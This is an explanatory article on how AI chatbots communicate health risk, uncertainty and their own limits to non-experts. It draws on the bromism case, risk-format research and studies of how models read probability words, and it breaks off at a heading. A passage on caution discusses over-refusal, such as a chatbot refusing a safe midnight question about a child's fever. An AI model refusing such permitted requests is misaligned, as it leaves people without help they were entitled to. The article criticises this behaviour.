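# How AI assistants should communicate uncertainty and risk to non-expert users

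## What an assistant should tell a non-expert, and when

AI assistants are chatbots that companies build on large language models (programs that learn to write replies by training on huge amounts of text) and offer to the public. People with no training in medicine or science ask them about symptoms, medicines, research findings and homework. They often cannot tell whether an answer is right or whether what they plan to do is dangerous, so a good reply has to include more than the answer. Doctors and psychologists have studied for decades how people understand messages about risk. Research on how chatbots should word such messages is only a few years old, and most of its evidence comes from medicine.

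A 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. The man had read about the harm that table salt, or sodium chloride, can do, and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He got sodium bromide over the internet and used it in place of salt for three months, then went to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, with a bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal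 maximum of 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

It would be wrong to say that ChatGPT told the man to eat bromide. Only he knows what was in the chat, because the doctors never had the log. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and replies differ from one conversation to the next. By their account, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have asked. This one informal test of an old model establishes only that such a reply was possible.

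The danger of bromide was already known. Many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety once contained bromide salts, and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The US Food and Drug Administration ended the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989. The European Food Safety Authority's literature search for *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* found drowsiness, rashes and loss of appetite in adults with high intakes. Yet replacing salt with bromide was once medical advice for patients with epilepsy, who took bromide as a drug. According to *Bromide of Sodium*, a journal note from 1871, the compound tastes very like common salt and may replace it on bread and butter or in eggs. A reader who doesn't know that this advice was for epilepsy patients could poison themselves by following it.

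### Hazards, uncertainty and limits

Like a careful pharmacist, an assistant answering the man's question has three separate things to communicate. A hazard warning is a statement that something in the user's situation or plan could cause harm, with advice on what to do about it. Here, the assistant would tell the man not to eat sodium bromide, and to stop and see a doctor if he has been eating it. An uncertainty statement tells the user how likely the answer is to be wrong, or how firm the evidence is. A limits statement covers what the assistant cannot know or do in this case. For instance, it cannot see what the user means to do with the chemical or measure the bromide in his blood.

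An assistant can get any two of these right and still miss the third, so they shouldn't be lumped together as being "more careful" or "more honest about uncertainty". Suppose a model is 95% confident that bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and is right on 95% of questions like that. Its confidence is accurate, but the man still needed to be told about the danger. Adding "I am 95% sure" to the reply would not have helped him, and might have done harm, since he could have taken it as support for his plan.

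An assistant can also warn a user about risks but fail to convey how limited its evidence is. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal remedy helps with sleep. The assistant warns of a dangerous interaction with another drug and adds that it does not know what else the user takes, but then states flatly that the remedy works, when the only evidence is a couple of small trials. The user is reasonably safe but has a false belief about the remedy. Or suppose someone describes a mole. The assistant gives fair odds that it is harmless and lists the changes that should send a person to a doctor, but never mentions that a description is no substitute for an examination, so the user comes away feeling that someone has looked at the mole.

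An assistant should warn of a hazard whenever the harm would be serious and the user might plausibly do the harmful thing, however sure it is of everything else. Its uncertainty is worth mentioning if a different answer would change what the user does. Stating its limits matters most when the missing fact or examination would settle the question. Most replies need none of these statements, and adding all three to an answer about boiling eggs would teach people to skip them.

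A warning from ChatGPT seems to have worked in a case OpenAI published in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, says her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye, which the family put down to fatigue. Santoso typed in the symptoms, and ChatGPT clearly warned of a possible hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found that it was high and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in that eye. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such warnings help. But the warning stated the danger clearly while presenting the diagnosis as only a possibility, and the family could check her blood pressure at home within minutes.

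### Four sources of uncertainty

"I'm not sure" can mean several different things, and the user needs to know which.

Some uncertainty comes from chance. If a medicine upsets the stomach of one person in ten, doctors may know that figure precisely and still be unable to tell you whether you will be the one. Some comes from weak evidence. Nobody knows whether a certain supplement shortens colds, because the trials have been few and small. Some comes from missing facts about the user. Whether ibuprofen is safe for your headache depends on how healthy your kidneys are, whether you are pregnant and what else you take, and you may know all of that but not have mentioned it. Finally, the model can be wrong. For example, it might give a maximum dose that differs from the correct one on the leaflet in the box.

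Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove. Non-experts benefit more from distinguishing uncertainties by what to do next. When the outcome depends on chance, the assistant should give a number so the user can decide whether the risk is acceptable. When the evidence is weak, it should say that better studies could reverse the answer. When a fact is missing, it should ask for it, and when the model may be wrong, it should name somewhere to check, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist. An assistant that words all four as "I can't be certain, please consult a professional" leaves out the information the user could have acted on.

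In the bromide case, the important uncertainty was what the man wanted a chloride substitute for. The assistant could probably have found out by asking him one question, but not by reading more chemistry. Such missing facts may be harder to recover when the person typing is not the patient. OpenAI estimates that more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week in the US ask about healthcare for someone else (October 2026 figure, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities*, 2026). A daughter asking on her father's behalf may not know which tablets he takes or whether his pain moves when he lies down.

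### Terms for judging an assistant

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated at 80%, about 80% of the answers it labels "80% sure" are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An assistant can be calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, if it is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help users tell which answers to doubt.

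Appropriate reliance means the user follows the assistant when it is right but not when it is wrong. This depends on the user as much as on the assistant, so improving the assistant's confidence estimates may not make reliance more appropriate if users ignore or misread them.

A disclaimer is a general notice about the assistant that stays the same whatever the answer says. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide report for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, which say its services are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition. Those terms are the same for someone planning to eat bromide and someone asking about vitamin C. A limits statement, such as "I can't see the rash," changes with the case.

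Abstention means declining to answer because the model is too unsure of the answer. Over-refusal means withholding help on a request that is safe to answer, such as a request to explain what a routine blood test measures. The two can look identical to the user, but abstention may be the best thing an assistant can do, while over-refusal is always a mistake.

### How many people ask

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, citing OpenAI's own study, notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, so the number of people is probably somewhat lower. Rijo's (2026) *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice is now the largest category of request, at 28.1%,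 while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024.

Health is a large part of what people ask ChatGPT about. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or a little over 200 million people. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly figure at more than 230 million in June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it at more than 300 million in July. OpenAI uses both "healthcare" and "health and wellness" to describe these questions, so the growth rate is rough.

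Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent count, based on a year of ChatGPT conversations volunteered by a panel of Americans, 3.4 million in all. A language model sorted the conversations by main subject. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2%, and 49% of the adults had at least one conversation that touched on it. Health's share peaks at about one in eight conversations around five and six in the morning. Schoolwork climbs in late August and falls by half over the winter break.

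In July, OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT in the US. It lets adults with free or paid accounts connect their medical records and Apple Health data. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) had presented an earlier version in January as a dedicated health experience. Among people with access to that version, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the assistant can now draw on the records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The records should fill in some missing facts, though not reliably. OpenAI cautions that they may still list a medicine the user has stopped taking.

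### Better answers, and what remains

Diagnostic accuracy has risen quickly. When Microsoft tested its own AI system on very hard simulated cases, the system found the right diagnosis far more often than generalist physicians did. Answers to everyday health questions have also improved. OpenAI had physicians write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians gave higher ratings to the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model on free accounts. The model's replies also missed fewer red flags and failed less often to ask for context. Over two months, the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71%. OpenAI reported the drop but not the underlying rate, and with billions of health messages a week, even a small share of faulty replies affects many people.

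As wrong answers become rarer, a growing share of problems will come from correct answers that people misunderstand or that leave out what they needed. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question and the five most common health questions to four chatbots in October. None repeated the bromide mistake, but he criticized the answers for what they left out. This was one writer's informal test, but it fits what one would expect. Microsoft's system could also question its simulated patients and order tests, whereas a chatbot may have only what the user thought to type.

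Users are unlikely to catch the errors that remain in an answer. In the political conversations that Rutgers University studied, people asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they were mostly asserting a view they already held. People may check more when their own health is at stake, but some checking will happen outside the chat and won't be logged. We don't know how much they check, but an assistant can't count on them to question its answers.

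### Too little caution and too much

When an assistant is not cautious enough, the user bears the consequences, sometimes including weeks in hospital, and so do the family and staff who look after them. Terms of service like OpenAI's leave those consequences with these people.

Too much caution also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist at Mount Sinai in New York, says that patients who turn to AI want "relief from the burden of uncertainty". He recalls doing a biopsy on a patient's worrying-looking bladder mass. If the man had asked a chatbot before the result came back, Ramaswamy expects he would have got a long list of possibilities, including cancer, and three days of anxiety with nothing to do about it. Every item on such a list might be accurate, but Ramaswamy would have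 advised him not to think about it until the result arrived.

Needless warnings also send people to clinics, which then have less time for other patients, and a refusal does the most harm where there is nobody else to ask. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from parts of the US that are over half an hour's drive from a general hospital, and found that seven in ten health conversations take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm. Most of the day lies outside those hours, so this doesn't prove that people prefer a chatbot at night, but "ask your doctor" is not much use to them until morning. Doctors write a case report when a man poisons himself, but nobody writes one about the parent who asked a safe question about a child's fever at midnight and got a refusal, so the public record probably overrepresents harm from reckless answers compared with harm from refusals.

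## How non-experts understand words and numbers about risk

An assistant can unintentionally frighten or reassure people by how it words a risk. A woman who reads that her contraceptive pill doubles the risk of a blood clot may stop taking it. If she reads that the pill causes a clot in one more woman in 10,000 each year, she may carry on, though both sentences can describe the same study. Researchers have compared wordings like these since the 1960s, mostly in leaflets, news articles and invented medical cases. The difficulties lie mostly with how people read these wordings, so people who use chatbots are likely to have them too.

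### A doubled risk

Suppose 1 in 10,000 women who don't take a certain pill get a clot in a year, compared with 2 in 10,000 who do. The relative risk is the second rate divided by the first, which is 2, so a newspaper can truthfully report that the pill doubles the risk or raises it by 100%. The absolute increase is the second rate minus the first, which is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. If the pill is the cause, then out of 10,000 women who take it for a year, one gets a clot she would have got anyway, one gets a clot because of the pill, and 9,998 get none.

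A medicine that raises the chance of nausea from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100 also has a relative risk of 2, but it makes 1,000 extra people in every 10,000 feel sick. Someone who hears only that the risk "doubled" can't tell the two medicines apart.

Absolute figures can also mislead, because a risk that is small for each person can still harm many people. If ten million women take the pill, it causes 1,000 extra clots a year, which a health ministry should care about even if each woman can reasonably accept her share of the risk. An absolute figure also depends on a starting risk, which varies with age, smoking and many other factors, so an assistant that doesn't know these details about the user has to say whose risk it is quoting. Mixing relative and absolute figures is worse than using either alone. An advertiser could write that a drug "halves" strokes but raises serious bleeds by only "0.01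 percentage points", even though the drug prevents one stroke and causes one serious bleed for every 10,000 people.

People can also miss the difference between whether something causes harm and how much harm it causes. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens, which reflects how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes the alarm that followed largely to a failure to make clear that the category doesn't measure the size of the risk.

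Risks are harder to compare when their denominators differ. To see that a risk of 1 in 250 is larger than a risk of 1 in 400, the reader has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller danger. With a common denominator, the risks become 40 and 25 in 10,000, and the reader can just compare 40 with 25. The "1 in X" form seems to distort judgement even of a single risk. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a systematic review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), lists it among the formats that change how likely an event seems. In an experiment described in *From numerical to empathy*, people gave estimates about 24 points higher for small probabilities in the "1 in X" form than in the "X in 100" form, but lower estimates for large probabilities. The confidence intervals were wide, so the direction of these effects is more believable than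 their size.

### A positive screening result

The best-known result in this field concerns medical tests. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reused an earlier problem about breast cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of women aged forty who attend screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. The task is to estimate how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

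Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Multiply the 1% by the 80% to get the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, then divide by the share of all women who test positive for any reason:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

In one screening problem, a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. In a 1982 report that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put that chance between 70% and 80%. They had apparently confused it with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive.

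Natural frequencies give the same information as plain counts of cases, like those a doctor might tally over the years. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8%. The reader no longer has to multiply, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. This works only if every count comes from the same 1,000 women. "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of 1,000 women without it" are also frequencies, but each starts from a new total, so the reader has to account for the rarity of the disease separately.

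When given natural frequencies (counts of cases instead of percentages), people with no statistical training used Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers. The format also helps professionals. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive stool test. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. Of another 24 physicians who received the information as natural frequencies, 16 found the correct answer.

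Later work suggests the effect is real but more modest. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who fail with natural frequencies first convert the counts back into probabilities. In a preregistered trial with 329 medical and psychology students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2% solved the problem with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios, another way to present the same calculation. The advantage was smaller among students who had never met such a problem, who are probably most like ordinary users.

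In all these experiments, people had to work out the answer themselves. An assistant can do the calculation for the user and report that about 8 in every 100 women with a positive mammogram turn out to have cancer. It can then use the counts to show why, so that the user can believe a figure that seems far too low. Researchers have tested this use of counts much less thoroughly. The result also depends on the starting figure of 1%, which applies to women at routine screening. A woman who had a mammogram because she had found a lump would need a calculation with a different starting figure.

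### Gains and losses

Saying that 90 in 100 patients survive a treatment gives the same information as saying that it kills 10 in 100, but the choice of wording can change how people feel about the risk. Psychologists call this gain-loss framing. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* tested it on drug side effects (nocebo effects are symptoms that people get because they expect them). In three of four hypothetical cases, people thought side effects were more likely when they read how many patients get them than when they read how many don't. They also thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies rather than percentages, which is a drawback of using frequencies everywhere. Participants put their own risk well above the figure they had just read, though for two of the medicines the answer scale was too coarse to record risks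 as small as the real ones.

Two randomised trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* seem to contradict this. Neither the framing nor the number format affected how well students and consumers understood summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because these trials measured comprehension, while the other experiments measured how likely a side effect seemed. A person can understand that 10 in 100 die and still find it more alarming than 90 in 100 surviving. Giving both halves ("10 in 100 get a headache and 90 don't") takes the assistant only a few more words and avoids pushing the user towards alarm or reassurance.

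### What readers take "common" to mean

Many people have low numeracy, which means they find it hard to understand and use numbers, and doctors often respond by leaving the numbers out. In one survey, family physicians used figures or graphs in only 27% of visits when describing the risk of heart disease. Written information for patients often leaves numbers out too. *PlainPairs* (2026) is a collection of US medicine labels that pairs the text for prescribers with the text for patients. In it, 91.5% of the sections on adverse reactions for prescribers contain a percentage, compared with 3.3% of the Medication Guides for patients. Patients therefore usually learn that a reaction can happen, but not how often it occurred in trials.

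Words are a poor substitute for numbers because readers disagree widely about how likely a word like "rare" or "common" means. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such terms in health. Average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and those of "common" from 34% to 71%. Individuals differed far more. In the few studies that reported the full range, people read "rare" as anything from 0 to 80% and "common" as anything from 10% to 100%.

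The European Commission tried to standardize the words that medicine leaflets use for the frequency of side effects. A "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of patients, and a "rare" one affects 0.01% to 0.1%. Most readers don't know these definitions exist. In two studies with 1,053 participants, an average of 70.1% gave a figure outside the official range, and they did worst on the rarest events. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, a hundred times the top of the Commission's range.

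Describing side effects in words makes medicines seem more dangerous than they are. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people consistently thought side effects were more likely when the risk was described in words than when it was given in numbers.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people interpreted these terms in sentences from the panel's reports, and repeated the test in 24 countries in a 2014 study. Readers took both terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the term, readers' interpretations moved closer to the panel's meaning and they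 distinguished the terms better. A table of definitions elsewhere in the document helps less because readers have to look for it.

The percentages that people assign to words like "likely" should not be treated as exact meanings, because they depend on how researchers ask. In a 2025 study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 54% of people who used the warnings and answered in frequencies put "likely" at 50% or below, compared with 18% of those who answered in percentages. Professional forecasters who answered in frequencies were no different from the public.

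### How chatbots read the same words

Someone who reads "common" on a leaflet may well ask a chatbot what it means. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put such questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025. They gave each chatbot 800 prompts, worded as a patient might word them, using ten terms from the earlier review. The prompts varied in how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

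ChatGPT gave no number in 93.5% of prompts, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. So the people with most reason to want a number were the least likely to get one. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer. A chatbot has good reason to hesitate over a risk word without context, since its meaning depends on who wrote it. A useful reply would ask whether the word comes from a European leaflet, or give the Commission's range and explain when it applies.

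In a second experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to give a single number. The table compares their average answers for mild conditions and calm questions with the official meanings and lay readers' answers.

| Term | Commission's meaning | Average lay reading | Averages of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 9.5–15.0% |
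| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 41.8–80.0% |

Every chatbot put "common" above the Commission's ceiling of 10%. Claude came closest at 16.5%, while Gemini's 65.5% was higher than the average layperson's estimate. Jackson and colleagues conclude that chatbots follow lay usage more than official guidance and may amplify patients' misunderstandings. That seems right for "common", but for "rare" the chatbots gave lower figures than lay readers did, though even the lowest average was 16 times the official maximum. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, the figures also changed with the patient's tone or the severity of the illness, although a word on a leaflet means the same however worried the reader is.

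In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to eleven probability words. They compared the answers with a benchmark pooled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but tended to give them higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. If a model also uses the words this way when it writes, a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" will picture a smaller chance than the model estimated and be falsely reassured.

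Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models use the words consistently, by asking for a word to fit a number and then, separately, for a number to fit that word. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original. Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, so a developer building a health app on a small model shouldn't assume that it handles these words as well as the large ones.

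Choosing a word for a known probability is a slightly different skill, which an assistant needs when it turns a risk calculator's output into a sentence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of simulated predictions about topics such as cancer, floods and restaurants, and asked them to describe each set with one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly chose the same word when they saw the same numbers again, but their words matched the size of the probabilities poorly, and matched how firm the predictions were even less well. Giving the models the key statistics already calculated didn't fix this. The result is a poor guide to the best current assistants because seven of the nine were open models, most of them small, though GPT-5.4 was also tested. Nobody seems to have tried Jackson and colleagues' questions from patients on recent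 models, so we don't know whether today's assistants still avoid numbers when someone sounds frightened.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often keep quiet about uncertainty because they expect that disclosing it would reduce the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people, then in a trial on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

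In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence stating that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. Trust in the people behind the figure stayed about the same with the range and fell slightly with the sentence, from 4.55 to 4.19.

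Across the four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, but the range had no measurable effect on it. On the BBC site, readers of a real article saw unemployment given as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimate with the range 3.7% to 4.1%, and their trust didn't differ between versions. The online experiments suggest that a word like "estimated" is harmless mainly because people don't notice it. People who read it considered the figure no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone did.

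Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. They saw this figure alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a vague statement that it was uncertain. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no detectable effect on trust, and the vague statement lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

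Losing some trust in a number can be reasonable, because someone who thought it was exact and learns that it isn't should rely on it somewhat less. The vague sentence also made the figures seem far more uncertain than the range did, because it sets no limits and readers have to imagine some. That could account for much of the difference in trust. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed, so an assistant probably has to say whether a range is wide or narrow for its subject.

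Other experiments had more mixed results. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the US in which participants saw the margin of error for a study of whether glasses protect against COVID-19. When it was combined with plain language, participants in Norway rated the information as less trustworthy, but the effect was not clear in the US. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants in earlier studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% saw it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups on breast screening, women with less education found a confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while better-educated women wanted to see it.

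People also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, report that people often react badly when told that experts disagree, but that stating a study's limitations, such as a small sample, usually does little harm and sometimes raises trust.

Most of these experiments stop minutes after participants read the message, before they could find out that a confident claim was wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people do find out, in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants read either a confident or an openly uncertain announcement about how well a vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust in the government's representative fell less among those who had first been told about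 the uncertainty. This later reaction matters more for an assistant that people return to every week than for a leaflet. But these experiments tested statements by officials and scientists, and people may judge a chatbot differently, so researchers have run separate experiments on hedged chatbot answers.

### Wording that the evidence supports

A user whose European leaflet lists dizziness as a common side effect might ask whether to worry. A good reply would explain that "common" on such a leaflet means that between 1 and 10 of every 100 people who take the medicine get dizzy, so at least 90 don't. This tells the user what number the word stands for, which group it describes, and how many people do and don't get dizzy. If the leaflet is American and has no figures, the assistant can often find them in the prescriber's version of the label. It should then also give the rate among people who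 took a placebo, because some of them get dizzy too.

There is a strong case for using numbers and a weaker one for keeping words like "common" beside them. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read words alone overestimated the risks more than people who read words with numbers. But in a 2014 trial included by Andreadis and colleagues, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf found that adding a word like "common" to the number made the risk seem higher than the number alone did. AI assistants should probably leave out the official words unless the user mentions one.

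A statement of risk over time should specify the group and the period. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" specifies neither. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends wording such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". When comparing risks, the assistant should keep the denominator fixed and give the absolute risks with and without the treatment before saying that the treatment doubles or halves the risk. When explaining a test result, it should do the calculation for the user and show the counts.

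The choice between frequencies (such as "3 in 100") and percentages is less clear-cut. Frequencies clearly help when one probability depends on another, as in screening. For a single risk, the guide accepts either format, and frequencies may make side effects seem more likely, so an assistant can reasonably use whichever format the user used.

It is also unclear how many people want numbers. Most participants preferred them, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found. A later review by Ancker and colleagues, which shared some authors with the first, judged the evidence on preferences weak. People with low numeracy tend to be less comfortable with numbers, which is a reason to give one clear number instead of five and offer to explain it.

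The evidence that format changes people's perceptions of risk is far stronger than the evidence that it changes their behaviour, even though Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) count 1,119 findings on communicating probabilities, from 316 papers. Honest wording can also make good advice less persuasive. In the trials in Norway and the US, people who read about the uncertainty were less inclined to wear protective glasses. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, and an assistant whose job is to inform people should accept it.

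Giving a range for an uncertain estimate damages trust less than remarking that the figure might be off, if the range comes from a study or an official source. An assistant without such a range should say where the evidence falls short, for example that the only trial had 40 patients, and should not invent a range to sound precise.

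## How a model estimates its own uncertainty and puts it into words

An assistant can pass on a range that a study reports, but no study reports how likely the assistant's own answer is to be wrong, so that estimate has to come from the model. Developers can get one by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers, asking it for a number, or training a second program on its internal activations. The model must then put the estimate into words, which models do badly even when the estimate is fairly accurate.

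### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. These probabilities require no extra computation, but they measure how likely a wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a model gives 50% to starting its answer with "paracetamol" and 45% to "acetaminophen". Those are two names for one drug, so the model gives that drug 95% in total, though neither name looks very likely by itself. Models that reason at length before answering have the opposite problem. Once the reasoning has reached "200 mg", the model will write "200" with a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was.

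Repeated sampling gets round the problem of wording. A developer puts the same question to the model 10 or 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how many answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues used a refined version, semantic entropy, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It groups the answers by meaning and then measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Say a model answers ten times how long to wait between two doses of a medicine. Six answers mean four hours, three mean six hours and one means eight, which gives an entropy of 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and another model has to judge which of them mean the same thing. The method also can't detect a mistake that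 the model makes every time. If the training text repeats a myth often enough, all ten answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0.

Asking the model for a number takes a few extra tokens and works in any chatbot. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, so patterns in the training text can shape it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted percentages in several kinds of writing. "100%" turned up very often in newspaper articles, where people say they are absolutely certain, and "50%" was far more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model may therefore write "90% sure" partly because people often write that number.

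A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. The developer collects answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe learns which patterns go with the wrong ones. Running a probe takes little compute, but marking the answers takes a lot of work, and building a probe requires access to the model's internals. Probes also tend to do badly on questions unlike those they were trained on. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take this as a sign that the model often lacks the information needed to spot an error. Other researchers think models do represent what is true, but that today's probes are too crude to detect it. Either way, a developer should test a probe on the questions its own users ask before relying on it.

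A user of an ordinary chat app can get only the number the model states when asked how confident it is. They can imitate sampling by asking the same question in several new chats, but someone with chest pain should not spend time on that. A company that builds a health app on another firm's model can use sampling and stated numbers, plus token probabilities if the provider releases them. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

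Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model's estimates of whether its answers were right could be well calibrated. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed in 2023 that calibration got worse in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that training on human ratings made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence levels that models state in words or numbers, which helps explain why so many researchers now simply ask a model how confident it is. Those models are long out of date, so the findings are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model is calibrated.

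### Scoring the estimates

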